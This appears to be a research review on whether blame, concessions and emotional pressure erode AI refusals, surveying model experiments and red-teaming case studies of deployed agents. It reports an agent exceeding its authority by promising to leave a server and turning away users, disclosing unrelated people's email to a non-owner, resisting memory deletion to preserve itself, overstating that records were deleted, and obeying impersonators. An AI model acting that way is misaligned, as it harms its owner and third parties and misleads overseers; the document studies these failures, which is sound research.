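| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 (not significant) |
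| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |

The technique worked on four of Anthropic's five models and backfired on the fifth, Haiku 4.5, as well as on the largest models from OpenAI and Google. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar baselines but moved in opposite directions, with 29 of the 60 requests moving Opus 5 up and Gemini 3.1 Pro down. Size and age don't explain the pattern; Opus 4.8, for example, is newer than Opus 4.5 but gained less.

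Asking a harmless question first lowered compliance on every model, by 3.7 to 34.5 points, although the drop was not significant for the two models with the lowest baselines. Whether the technique appears to work therefore depends heavily on the comparison. Haiku 4.5 answered 29.8% of the small requests when asked directly, 13.8% after the larger version, and 0.3% after a harmless question. Compliance after the larger version was thus higher than after a harmless question but lower than when the model was asked directly.

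Both graders recorded an outright refusal of the larger request in only 57.5% of Opus 5's conversations. In many of the rest, it gave at least part of the ranking and then answered the small request about 97% of the time, compared with 42.3% after an outright refusal. Roughly three in five of the opinions it gave in this condition therefore did not follow an outright refusal. This does not explain all of the gain on Opus 5, because the items that drew outright refusals were also harder to begin with. When Jordan restricted the comparison to outright refusals, the gain was 33.7 points with items weighted equally and 27.0 with conversations weighted equally.

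Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were tested in both experiments. All three complied more often after the bigger favour, but none complied significantly more often after a concession, and Haiku 4.5's compliance fell by 16 points. The requests were too different for an exact comparison, but if one learned norm of returning what one receives explained both results, favours and concessions should at least change compliance in the same direction, and on Haiku 4.5 they did not. For GPT-5 mini, an earlier agreement had a much larger effect than an earlier refusal. By Jordan's account, commitment raised its compliance by 33.1 points in the study by Meincke and colleagues, compared with 5.2 points for the concession.

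### Why refusals from public benchmarks did not move

The 60 requests ask for a hedged opinion about an institution, which developers' rules generally allow, so they are not typical of what models refuse. To find more ordinary refusals, Jordan gave six of the models all 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets. For each model, Jordan kept the requests that it sometimes refused and sometimes answered, leaving out those from the plainly harmful sets. This produced 399 model-request pairs.

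The technique produced no significant rise on any model for these requests. The largest rise was 4.0 points, on GPT-5 mini. Opus 5 fell by 13.3 points, but with only 30 requests the true change could be anything from a fall of 33.3 points to a rise of 6.7. When Jordan counted only the conversations in which the model had refused the larger request, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by 16.0 points and Gemini 3 Flash by 28.0. Neither fall is likely to be due to chance.

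Jordan attributes the difference to the kind of answer requested. Two classifier models sorted the refused prompts by whether a full answer would give the user something to use, such as a procedure, script or template, or only an explanation or opinion. Of the refused prompts on which the classifiers agreed, 91.7% were requests for something usable.

The models also refused the opinion and benchmark requests for different reasons. For 53 of the 60 opinion requests, two independent coders agreed that the model had declined because it lacked the knowledge to answer. In a sample of 20 benchmark refusals, a single coder found that the model had always objected to the requested content. A concession can address a lack of knowledge, because a personal opinion needs less evidence than an objective ranking of a whole industry. It does not address an objection to the content, because a model that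 considers a script wrong to write has the same reason to refuse a shorter version.

To test this, Jordan had 265 refused requests for usable content rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of them on every attempt. If the rewriting had made no difference, they would have done so for about 29. This is strong evidence that the refusals depended on what the user would receive, although Jordan did not run a control that reworded the requests while still asking for usable content. The rewriting doesn't get around the safeguard, because the user receives an explanation rather than a script.

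The evidence that concessions help with requests for explanations is weaker. In one comparison across six models, concessions raised compliance by 20.5 points for explanations and opinions and lowered it by 11.7 points for usable content, but each request had only one conversation per condition. A more thorough run on Haiku 4.5 showed a similar pattern, but the result was not statistically significant. When Jordan pooled the explanation requests from five models, the gain was 6.4 points, which was compatible with no effect.

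In the parcel story, the other customer's address is information someone could use. If Jordan's results extend to agents with access to real records, a customer who wanted one address would probably gain nothing by first demanding the shop's whole delivery list. Neither experiment tested such an agent.

### Does refusing leave a model in debt?

If refusing a request leaves a model with something like a debt to the user, the model should be more likely to grant that user's next request, and it should make little difference whether that request is a smaller version of the first or concerns something else. Jordan's fourth condition tests this by giving the model an outsized request about, say, airlines, which it usually refuses, and then the small request about advertising agencies. The same user makes both requests, which removes the weakness of the 1975 experiment with two organisations.

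Jordan made this comparison in a separate set of conversations, so the baselines differ from the earlier ones by up to about two points.

| Model | Direct baseline | After an unrelated large request | After the larger version of the same request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 27.2% | 44.0% | 65.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | 5.7% | 16.3% | 32.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.0% | 13.5% | 36.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 18.3% |
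| GPT-5 mini | 45.8% | 33.0% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 59.2% | 35.3% | 41.2% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 30.8% | 0.3% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.2% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

All nine models complied less after the unrelated request than after the related one. The gap ranged from 0.7 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered almost nothing either way, to 22.8 on Sonnet 5. It was significant on seven models, so a general debt cannot explain the whole effect on any of those seven. The unrelated refusal significantly lowered compliance on five models, by 11.8 to 30.5 points, much as it did with people in 1975.

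Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 are the exceptions. An unrelated refusal raised their compliance by 16.8 and 10.7 points respectively, 44% and 40% of the increase from a related refusal. A general debt could explain this result, but so could contrast, which is Jordan's reading: a modest request looks reasonable after an extreme one, even on a different subject. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

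The results are also consistent with a narrower kind of debt. A model that has refused to rank advertising agencies might be readier to make up for it with help on the same subject. That would produce the same results as reciprocal concessions, and as Jordan's preferred explanation, that the model keeps to the terms of its earlier refusal. A change of subject may also lower compliance by itself and so hide a small general debt. To rule that out, Jordan would have needed a condition that began with a harmless question on an unrelated topic.

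A larger limitation is that nothing in these conversations gave the model a reason for guilt. In Jordan's experiment, the user asked the model to call people fools, it usually declined, and the user moved on without complaining or claiming to be hurt. In the human experiments, the large request was for a good cause, so refusing it might well make someone feel guilty. The results therefore count against the idea that refusing alone creates a debt, but they do not show what happens when a user presents the refusal as a harm.

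Asking on behalf of a good cause has made no clear difference so far. Haiku 4.5 refused 74.8% of requests that would benefit others and 76.5% of matched requests that would benefit the user, a difference well within chance. In a small follow-up, the concession raised compliance by 5.0 points for requests that would benefit others and lowered it by 10.9 points for those that would benefit the user, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. Explanations based on guilt and social responsibility predict a gap in this direction, but the test involved only 27 requests and one model.

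Models in Jordan's data also often ended a refusal with something close to an offer of repair, proposing what they could do instead. Opus 5 did so in 90.1% of its refusals of the larger request and Haiku 4.5 in 66.2%. When the offer already covered the small request, the odds that the concession would succeed were about five times higher. This association resembles the third step in the parcel story, where the agent's own search for a remedy leads it towards a concession, but it disappeared once Jordan accounted for what the request asked for and whether the model had really refused the larger one. An offer also never made a request for usable content succeed. Models may simply make such offers when they are already close to agreeing. Jordan suggests testing this directly by inserting the same refusal into the conversation with and without the offer and seeing whether the model's next answer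 changes.

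## Blame and distress in the user's messages: tests on models

A user can express blame or distress in a single request or build it up over a conversation. Researchers have tested emotional wording on large sets of harmful requests, but few of their conditions involve blame. In conversations, they have mostly measured whether a model changes its answer when a user objects. A model is usually free to change its answer, so this differs from measuring whether it crosses a boundary.

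### One request in eleven tones

Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, took 512 harmful requests from three public test sets and rewrote each in 11 tones. For each tone, they made one version with a fixed template and had GPT-4.1 write another in more natural language. They tested 16 models, most of them open models of modest size, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The table gives compliance rates for two of the test sets. Its first row shows the 16 models' average rates for the original requests.

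| Tone of the request | MultiJail | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 4.9% | 10.4% |
| Curious | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Fearful | 6.9% | 13.2% |
| Compassionate | 6.7% | 12.2% |
| Sad | 5.2% | 9.8% |
| Polite | 4.4% | 7.8% |
| Flattering | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| Pleading | 4.0% | 4.7% |
| Angry | 3.9% | 4.4% |
| Threatening | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| Scolding | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Passive-aggressive | 2.7% | 2.3% |

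Scolding, the tone closest to guilt framing, was one of the least successful. Sadness did better, and fear better still. In research on people, guilt appeals that blamed the reader also did worse than those that did not. But scolding only loosely resembles guilt framing, because it expresses disapproval without necessarily claiming that the model caused any harm, and it doesn't present the answer as a way to make amends. Scolding may also have done poorly just because a hostile tone made the harmful requests look more malicious.

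It is less clear how the tones compare with the original wording. On these figures, scolding lowered compliance and fear raised it by two or three percentage points, but Panda and Rai report the tones and the models separately and may have averaged them differently. On the third test set, JailbreakHub, the original requests succeeded about 32% of the time, while the success rate for every tone was between 9.7% and 12.8%. Either all 11 tones lowered compliance there or the two sets of figures are not comparable.

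The largest rise that Panda and Rai report, 57 percentage points, covers all 11 versions of a request together rather than any one tone. It appears to count a request as successful if any version worked. By that count, the natural rewrites succeeded on HarmBench 36% of the time, averaged over the models, although no single tone got above 14%. Asking 11 times gives more chances of getting an answer than asking once, whatever the tone.

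### Distress, dependence and disappointment

*PrompTrend* collected 198 attack prompts from online communities in early 2025, altered each in 71 ways and tested the results on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Emotional manipulation produced harmful content in 4.9% of trials, compared with 2.7% for Base64, an encoding that turns text into an unreadable string of characters, and 2.0% for all attempts together. Claude 4 Sonnet was the most susceptible to emotional manipulation, at 11.2%. The paper describes stories of personal crisis or dead relatives, which appeal to sympathy but don't blame the model for anything.

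Padding a prompt with harmless text worked almost as well as an emotional story, at 4.4%. If the researchers tried each alteration once for every prompt and model, each rate rests on 1,782 trials, and a gap of half a percentage point could easily be due to chance. An emotional story also surrounds the request with harmless text, so the emotion may account for little of its success. To find out, the researchers would have needed a control, such as an equally long story with nothing sad in it.

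Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026), in *IndicSafeEval*, tested six persuasion strategies, none of them emotional, on five open models in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. The strategies succeeded in 57% to 71% of trials on average, and appeals to authority succeeded most often. The results suggest a difficulty in testing guilt across several languages. Llama-3-Nanda-10B-Chat, trained mainly on Hindi and English, complied with 68.3% of requests in Hindi and 23.2% in Punjabi. Mondal and colleagues caution that a low rate may reflect poor command of the language, because a short or incoherent answer is less likely to count as harmful.

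Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested messages closer to blame. They gave three Qwen3.5 models 296 clearly harmful requests, with and without a short ending expressing praise, trust, dependence or disappointment. In the dependence ending, the user describes a refusal as a betrayal, which resembles the version of guilt framing in which the refusal itself is the harm. In the disappointment ending, the user says they had expected better of the model than of other assistants.

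Each request received only one of the four endings, and the main results combine all four, so they don't show the separate effects of disappointment and dependence. Every ending also includes an instruction to answer directly, and that instruction, rather than the emotion, could have caused a fall in refusals.

The endings had at most a small effect on the two larger models as released. The changes that Wang and colleagues report imply that these models still refused a little over 90% of the requests with an ending attached, so the endings lowered their refusal rates by less than ten percentage points. After extra training on flattering answers, both models refused only about 65% of these requests. The largest model now refused only about 81% even without an ending, so emotion does not explain the whole drop. Adding the endings lowered its refusal rate by roughly another 17 points. Emotional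 pressure can evidently undermine refusals, but the clearest case is a model that researchers had deliberately trained to please.

### What models do when a user objects

Chatbots can apologise after very mild criticism. In one example from *Chatbot apologies* (2025), Gemini describes a surgeon as a tall, lean man, and the user asks why it assumed the surgeon was a man. Gemini tells the user they are absolutely right and apologises for perpetuating a stereotype.

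In work first posted in 2023, Laban and colleagues found that models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when a user simply asked whether they were sure. The models' accuracy fell by 17% on average.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, reply when a user objects to their answers. The models answered 210 questions that called for a fact, an explanation or advice. After each answer, the user objected in mild, medium or strong terms. Some objections disputed the claim or the evidence for it, while others questioned the model's competence, its right to give advice or the safety of its advice. The researchers collected 32,340 replies to these objections.

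The models kept their original claim in 65.0% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it with a different one in 1.5%. About 96% of their first answers to the factual questions were correct, so a user who disputed a fact was nearly always wrong. Because the overall rates also cover explanations and advice, which have no single correct answer, they are only a rough guide to how often a model abandons something true. The models differed greatly, with GPT-5.2 dropping its claim in 0.8% of replies and a small, older DeepSeek model doing so in about 40%.

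The models apologised explicitly in 32.7% of replies, and the rate rose from 22.5% after mild objections to 42.4% after strong ones. So apologies are less automatic than in the parcel story, although most of these objections disputed an answer rather than accusing the model of harming anyone.

An apology was also a poor sign that the model had changed its position. Models kept their claim 58.7% of the time when they apologised and 68.1% of the time when they did not. This modest gap is weak evidence that apologising leads a model to back down, because a strong objection could cause both.

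The objection closest to blame warned that the model's advice could cause real harm. In response, GPT-5.2 kept its advice 24.5 percentage points less often than its average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its advice 19.9 points more often than its average. Averaged across the two models, the effect would be close to zero.

Withdrawing advice after such a warning is also the cautious response. Guilt manipulation works only if blame makes a model less careful, so GPT-5.2's withdrawal is not evidence that the same accusation would get it to disclose a customer's address.

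### Changing an answer and dropping a refusal

Most measurements of sycophancy concern opinions and judgements that a model may freely revise. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, gave six models the same questions with the user leaning towards a particular answer in one version and away from it in the other. Their score is the base-10 logarithm of how often a model gave that answer in the first version divided by how often it did in the second. A score of zero means the user's view made no difference, and 0.3 means the model gave the answer about twice as often when the user leaned towards it.

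One set of questions came from 500 Reddit posts whose writers ask whether they behaved badly. On these, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52 (a ratio of about 3.3) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13 (a ratio of about 1.3). The models generally followed the user more when the user sounded more certain, and most consistently when the user phrased the view as an instruction. This is some support for the idea that demands work better than hints on models, although people often resist blunt demands. But on contested debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed less with a user who sounded certain.

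How far a model shifts its judgement also depends on how far the suggested position is from its own. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had eight models judge 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then showed them arguments for other positions. The models moved 30% to 50% of the way towards positions up to two points from their own, but only 7% to 24% of the way towards positions four or more points away. When the researchers tested four of the models on factual questions, three showed no clear effect of distance, and Qwen-3.7-Max did not move towards the suggested answer at all. A model that adjusts a moral judgement slightly under pressure may therefore still resist a complete reversal.

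None of these experiments includes a request that the model should refuse. Wang and colleagues did test whether sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests go together. They trained the Qwen models on flattering answers, in some cases with a technique that limits how much flattery a model learns. On the smallest model, the technique cut sycophantic replies by 43.0 percentage points compared with ordinary training, but the refusal rate for plain harmful requests also fell by 7.1 points. On the largest model, sycophancy fell by 53.5 points and refusals rose by only 1.7.

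When requests had emotional endings, however, selected versions of the three models that had learned less flattery refused 14.5 to 26.4 percentage points more of them than the versions with ordinary training. Wang and colleagues describe some of their settings as exploratory, so the true gains may be smaller. Still, sycophancy seems to affect a model's refusals more when the user applies emotional pressure than when the user simply asks. A low sycophancy score on opinion questions is therefore little assurance that a model will refuse a harmful request.

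### Apologising, paying and cooperating

In the parcel story, the agent's apology leads to an offer of repair, and the offer leads to a concession. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, studied a similar sequence in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard version of their game, each player received 2 penalty points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received none and the other received 10.

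The researchers told two copies of the same model how the opening round had ended, rather than having them play it. Each copy then decided whether to apologise, with a message of up to 30 words. After seeing each other's messages, both copies chose their next move. The researchers ran 8,640 games in all, with GPT-5.5, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely when they had cooperated. Mistral often apologised even though it had cooperated and its partner had defected. When it had no information about earlier rounds, it apologised every time this happened, and both copies then defected in all 30 of those games.

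The models also behaved differently after apologising. After defecting against a cooperative partner, Claude cooperated in the next round about 73% of the time if it had apologised and 41% if it had not. After both players had defected, Mistral was less likely to cooperate if it had apologised (about 49%) than if it had not (94%). GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated after apologising for a defection, but they apologised so consistently that there were no useful cases without an apology for comparison.

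In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take on some of its partner's penalty points. The table shows what happened after an agent defected against a cooperative partner. All four models apologised every time.

| Model | Offered compensation | Cooperated after offering it | Both players cooperated after the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 | 29 of 29 |
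| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 5 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

Neither an apology nor an offer of compensation reliably predicted a model's next move. Mistral always offered compensation, but then defected in 12 of 30 games. Gemini usually offered none, yet it cooperated in the next round in all 22 games where it only apologised. Claude and its partner both cooperated more often after an apology alone, in 9 of 16 games, than after an apology with compensation.

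Confusion may explain some of the mismatch between words and actions. Claude and Mistral sometimes recommended the defecting option as if it were the cooperative one. The models also gave up little by offering compensation, because the game ended after the next move and the transferred points never counted towards a final score.

The models chose when to apologise, so comparing games with and without an apology cannot show that apologising changed anything. One comparison does support a causal claim, because in some games the researchers supplied an account of the previous round, including who had apologised. After defecting against a cooperative partner, Claude apologised about 70% of the time when both players had apologised in that account, and 23% when only Claude had. The other player's apology made Claude more likely to apologise, which is the effect a user who says sorry first would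 be relying on. The experiment did not test whether it would also make Claude more likely to break a rule, because cooperating in this game does not break any rules.

### No controlled test of blame or apology

A search of recent preprints found no experiment that varies only the blame in a conversation, or only the model's apology, and then measures whether the model does something it should refuse. The search may have missed one. It also found no measurement of how often models drop a refusal after a user blames them for refusing.

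Existing studies together include most of the elements of such a test. Wang and colleagues kept the harmful request the same and changed only the ending, but they combined emotion with an instruction to answer, and there was no earlier refusal or mistake for the user to blame the model for. Meincke and colleagues used matched controls for seven kinds of persuasion, none of which was guilt. Jordan's conversations included real refusals, but the user never complained about them. Ufeoshi and colleagues gave the models a wrong to apologise for, but their test did not involve a safeguard.

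## A live test in which an agent was blamed for a real privacy breach

An incident from February 2026 is the closest anyone has come to observing the full sequence of accusation, apology and repair. A researcher blamed an agent called Ash for a privacy breach it really had committed. Ash apologised, offered a sensible repair, and then agreed to larger ones until it had promised to leave the chat server where it worked. Shapira and colleagues describe the incident in Case Study 7 of the 16 in their paper.

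### The agents and their testers

Ash was one of six agents that the researchers ran for about two weeks. Each agent had a virtual machine, an email account and access to a private server on Discord, a chat platform. Each could run any command on its machine and edit any of its own files, including those that held its instructions and memory. Twenty AI researchers had an open invitation to talk to the agents and try to break them.

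OpenClaw's own security advice warns against this arrangement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge in a revised version of the paper that the framework is not meant for agents that serve several users, and that people the owner doesn't trust should have no direct access to the agent's chat channels. Ash was therefore more exposed than a carefully configured personal assistant would be. The incident is still relevant to agents that have to talk to strangers, such as a shop's customer-service agent.

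At the start, the researchers told the agents to introduce themselves by email to members of the laboratory. Ash wrote an account of its first week of emailing and posted it on Discord and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The post named six researchers without their consent. Shapira and colleagues call the post autonomous, but in Case Study 1, which they cite, Ash's owner, Chris, had asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it. Chris may therefore share responsibility for the breach, although Ash took all the blame when someone complained.

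### From an apology to a promise to leave

One of the six, Alex, wrote in a public channel that the post felt like a violation of privacy. Ash replied that Alex was right to be upset and that it should have asked for consent. It offered to redact the name or remove the whole list.

Either step would have dealt with most of the complaint, but Alex dismissed the offer and demanded to see the full document, which Ash provided. Alex then said that Ash would keep violating people's privacy unless it deleted everything. Ash removed the researchers' names, email addresses and research descriptions from its long-term memory file and daily logs.

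Alex next wanted to inspect the memory file. Ash refused to show all of it and instead offered a diff, a list of the lines changed between two versions of a file. When Alex wanted the entire file deleted, Ash offered to do it, then withdrew the offer because deletion would be disproportionate, and Alex accused it of lying. Finally, Alex told Ash to leave the server. Ash agreed, then refused to respond to other users, who had nothing to do with the dispute.

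Ash had promised to leave the server, which it could not do because only an administrator could remove it. According to Shapira and colleagues, Alex kept up the pressure in the meantime, objecting to Ash answering anyone else and treating its continued presence as a further harm.

Ash still refused to delete the memory file when Alex offered forgiveness in exchange, saying it would "cease existing as a coherent agent". It kept refusing under pressure from several people, even after another agent argued that wiping a memory is not the same as dying.

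Ash had spent more than an hour promising to leave when Chris stepped in. Chris wrote that the server was Ash's and that Ash should kick out anyone who wanted it gone. Ash immediately said it would stay.

Short summaries of the case tend to leave out what Ash refused to do. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* reports that Ash complied with demands that included handing over internal files. On their project website, Shapira and colleagues write that Ash gave in after more than 12 "principled refusals". According to their paper, however, Ash withheld the full memory file, and the "refusals" were announcements that it was done responding.

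### How each repair led to a larger demand

Of the several mechanisms Shapira and colleagues identify, the most important is that Alex dismissed each repair as insufficient, even the proportionate one, which left Ash to look for a bigger one. Ash did stop at the memory file, so the conclusion in their discussion that it had no internal threshold at which making amends becomes self-destruction is too strong. But its limit came late and left the rest of its work unprotected.

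The second mechanism is that Ash's imprecise statements came to look like lies. After removing the names from its files, Ash claimed the record was gone. But the names were still in the text of the current conversation, which a model also works from. Another researcher, Adam, pointed out that Ash had acknowledged in a separate private conversation that it knew Alex. Ash correctly explained the difference between its stored memory and its current session, but by then the explanation sounded like an excuse.

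Shapira and colleagues consider each of Ash's statements defensible in isolation, but they also call the claim about the record misleading, so Alex's charge of dishonesty was partly fair. The diff also casts doubt on the claim, because Ash could produce one only if it still had the earlier version of the file, where the deleted details had probably survived too. If Ash had made a more exact statement, such as "I have removed your name from my memory files, but it is still in this conversation", Alex would have had less to use against it.

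Third, Ash could announce a boundary but not enforce it. It had no way to mute a channel or stop processing messages, so it replied whenever someone new addressed it, often to repeat that it was done responding. Shapira and colleagues point out that even an agent with perfect judgement would have failed here. Their statement that Ash ceased to respond to uninvolved users also needs qualifying, because Ash kept replying to people after it had stopped being useful to them.

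The order of the demands suggests an explanation other than guilt. They began small and grew, the reverse of the door-in-the-face technique, and Ash's earlier concessions may have made the later ones more likely whether or not it had apologised. In the persuasion experiments by Meincke and colleagues, where nobody blamed the model for anything, getting the model to agree to something small first had the largest effect of any tactic.

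### Did Ash confuse making amends with obeying?

Shapira and colleagues argue that Ash conflated the two. When Alex said that no fix could undo the harm, Ash responded with greater sacrifices and did not consider that the demands might be adversarial.

Ash's promise to leave is the best evidence for this view. Leaving would not have removed any names from the post or restored anyone's privacy. At most, it would have spared Alex from meeting Ash on that server, and the only reason to consider it a repair was that Alex had demanded it.

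The refusals are evidence against the view that Ash simply obeyed, because an obedient agent would have shown Alex the memory file and then deleted it. Ash first refused to delete the file because deletion would be disproportionate, a good reason that could have applied equally well to leaving the server. Its later reason concerned its own continuity. Neither reason was that Chris owned Ash and Alex therefore had no authority over the file.

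Ash may also have been too ready to do what non-owners asked, whether or not it had done something wrong. In Case Study 1, a researcher called Natalie emailed Ash a fictional password and asked it to keep the secret. Ash revealed on Discord that a secret existed, and Natalie then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, so it listed alternatives, including resetting the whole email account. Natalie chose the reset and confirmed the choice when Ash checked. Ash wiped its local email setup, which Chris had to reinstall by hand, and reported that the secret was gone. Chris then found the message still in the online mailbox.

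In both cases, a non-owner kept pressing until Ash accepted a drastic remedy that hurt its owner and did not undo the original harm. But Shapira and colleagues describe Natalie, the non-owner in Case Study 1, as persistent rather than reproachful. If persistence was enough there, it may also explain much of Ash's behavior in Case Study 7.

### Which concessions went too far

None of Ash's concessions to Alex involved dangerous content, and Shapira and colleagues mention no instruction from Chris specifically forbidding them. So whether Ash crossed a boundary depends on what it had the authority to give away. The table shows what each concession did for Alex and who else it affected.

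| Concession | Did it address the complaint? | Who else it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Offering to redact the name or remove the list | Yes | Almost nobody |
| Showing Alex the full document | Yes, and Ash had already published it | Almost nobody |
| Deleting the researchers' details from memory | Partly, by making another such post less likely | Chris, whose agent lost working records |
| Offering the diff | Partly, as proof of the deletion | The other researchers, whose details it would list |
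| Agreeing to leave the server | No | Chris and the other users |
| Refusing to respond to other users | No | Chris and the other users |

The first two concessions were reasonable responses to a fair complaint, and a safeguard that prevented them would have made Ash a worse agent. Deleting the stored details is harder to judge. Alex could fairly ask Ash to delete Alex's own details, but the others had not complained, and the records were part of work that Chris had assigned. Ash could have deleted Alex's entry and asked Chris about the rest.

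The diff would have shown Alex the other researchers' email addresses and research descriptions, because a diff of a deletion contains the deleted text. An agent eager to prove that it had protected people's privacy could easily have breached it again by sending the diff, which looks cautious because it reveals less than the whole file.

Ash clearly exceeded its authority when it agreed to leave and when it turned other users away. Chris was the one to decide whether Ash worked on that server, and Shapira and colleagues do not report that Ash consulted Chris first. The other users also lost out when Ash tried to make amends to Alex, much as bystanders did when guilty participants in de Hooge's experiment divided the birthday money. These two concessions are the best evidence in the case that an agent can exceed its authority while making amends, but they are much weaker evidence that blame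 would get an agent to do something its developer had trained it to refuse.

At about the time of the dispute with Alex, Natalie flattered Ash and asked it to forge the sender's address on an email as a test of skill. Ash refused, and kept refusing when she called it a harmless exercise. Its different responses to Alex and Natalie fit the pattern in people, who comply more after a transgression when the request seems good. However, nobody tested whether Ash would forge the address after being blamed for a mistake.

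### A second apology, followed by other people's email

A less well-known episode in Case Study 2 is closer to the parcel story, because Ash gave away information about third parties. On 6 February a researcher called Aditya, who was not Ash's owner, complained that Ash kept saying his emails were empty and blaming him for it, when the fault was in Ash's email system. Ash apologised repeatedly, including for suggesting a public channel without considering Aditya's privacy, and eventually got the system working.

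Later that morning, Aditya continued in a private channel. Ash had no memory of the earlier exchange, so Aditya supplied a transcript. Ash accepted it and apologised again for its mistakes. Aditya then said the email failure had made him late and asked for help finding some messages.

At first, Ash listed only Aditya's own four emails. When Aditya mentioned messages from colleagues, it offered to search for particular names or addresses. After a broader request, it produced a file of 124 email records with senders and subjects, most of which had nothing to do with Aditya. According to Shapira and colleagues, it later returned the contents of nine unrelated emails.

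This failure was more serious than promising to leave a server, because Ash disclosed private correspondence to someone with no right to it. It also closely followed the suspected chain, ending in a harmful concession that looked like part of the help. The transcript showed the model Ash's earlier apologies again just before the new requests. It is impossible to tell whether the apologies affected what Ash did, because Aditya also claimed to be short of time and widened the request in steps.

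Case Study 3 gives a reason to doubt that blame was necessary. Two days later, Aditya approached Jarvis, an agent that ran on the same model as Ash. He used an invented project and an urgent deadline, and did not accuse the agent of anything. Jarvis listed the emails in its owner's account and then returned their contents, including a bank account number and a social security number that the researchers had made up for the test. The comparison is loose because the two agents had different owners and histories, but it shows that this model would disclose other people's email to a non-owner who had not blamed it.

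### Two agents that rejected a manipulation

Shapira and colleagues contrast Ash's failure with Case Study 15. A researcher called Gabriele emailed two other agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy. The email said an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts and asked the agents to stop listening to the "fake" Andy. Both agents refused at once. Mira pointed to the urgency, the appeal to authority and the attempt to make it distrust people it already knew.

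The original paper concludes that the attack on Ash succeeded "precisely because" Ash had committed a genuine wrong, whereas Doug and Mira recognised a pattern of manipulation. This explanation is plausible, because an agent that has admitted a fault has more difficulty treating the next demand as an attack. Shapira and colleagues word the revised version more cautiously, saying that the appeal to emotion exploited a wrong that Ash recognised.

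The comparison cannot support the stronger claim, because the agents ran on different models and the cases differed in several other ways. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, while Doug and Mira ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table also includes Case Study 8, in which a researcher impersonated Ash's owner.

| | Case Study 7 | Case Study 15 | Case Study 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
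| Agent | Ash | Doug and Mira | Ash |
| Model | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
| Main claim | Ash had breached Alex's privacy | The sender was the agents' real owner | The sender was Ash's owner |
| Was it true? | Yes | No | No |
| Channel | Public Discord channel | Email | New private Discord channel |
| Outcome | Ash agreed to leave the server | Both agents refused | Ash gave up control of its files and its administration |

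Case Study 8 suggests that the truth of the complaint was not the deciding factor, because Ash also accepted a false claim there, without being blamed for anything. Ash first rejected an impersonator of its owner, Chris, because the impersonator's permanent Discord user number did not match. It accepted the same claim when the impersonator opened a new private channel under Chris's display name. However, a matching display name is better evidence of identity than an email from an unexpected address.

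Case Study 8 also weakens the idea that Ash had a firm limit on deleting its memory. Five days after the dispute with Alex began, Ash mistook an impersonator for its owner and wiped its stored files at the impersonator's request. These included the memory file, which Ash had refused to delete for Alex, whom it had wronged. This is some evidence that apparent authority got Ash to go further than guilt did, though Ash was in a new conversation and the two researchers applied different amounts of pressure.

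Doug and Mira's success was also less secure than it looks, because they might well have rejected Gabriele's story even if it had been true. To check it, they asked for confirmation through Andy's Discord account, which the email said an impostor controlled. Each then took the other's agreement as reassurance. They also rejected every other proof of identity that Gabriele offered, so if Andy really had lost the account, Andy would have had no way to convince them.

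### How much one episode can establish

Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out whether certain failures were possible in a realistic setting, not how often they happen, so one clear example is enough. Case Study 7 shows that an agent with real tools can go from a justified apology to concessions that harm its owner and other users.

The test does not give a failure rate, because the testers chose their own tactics, changed them as they went, and did not document every unsuccessful attempt. No one made the same demands of Ash without blaming it, or blamed it for a breach that had not happened. The public setting, the number of people involved, Alex's persistence and the gradual growth of the demands could each have produced some or all of the result.

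The factual account is probably reliable. The researchers published their chat logs and used an AI coding tool to help check the paper against them. Some of the other cases changed considerably in the revised version by Shapira and colleagues. A conversation between two agents, first reported as lasting at least nine days, had lasted about an hour. But the order of events in Case Study 7 stayed the same.

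Doug, an agent that ran on Claude, openly revealed Andy's private email address while refusing to arrange a meeting for a non-owner. Confronting Doug about this real privacy breach would have been easy and would have provided the most useful missing comparison, but the researchers do not report that anyone did so.

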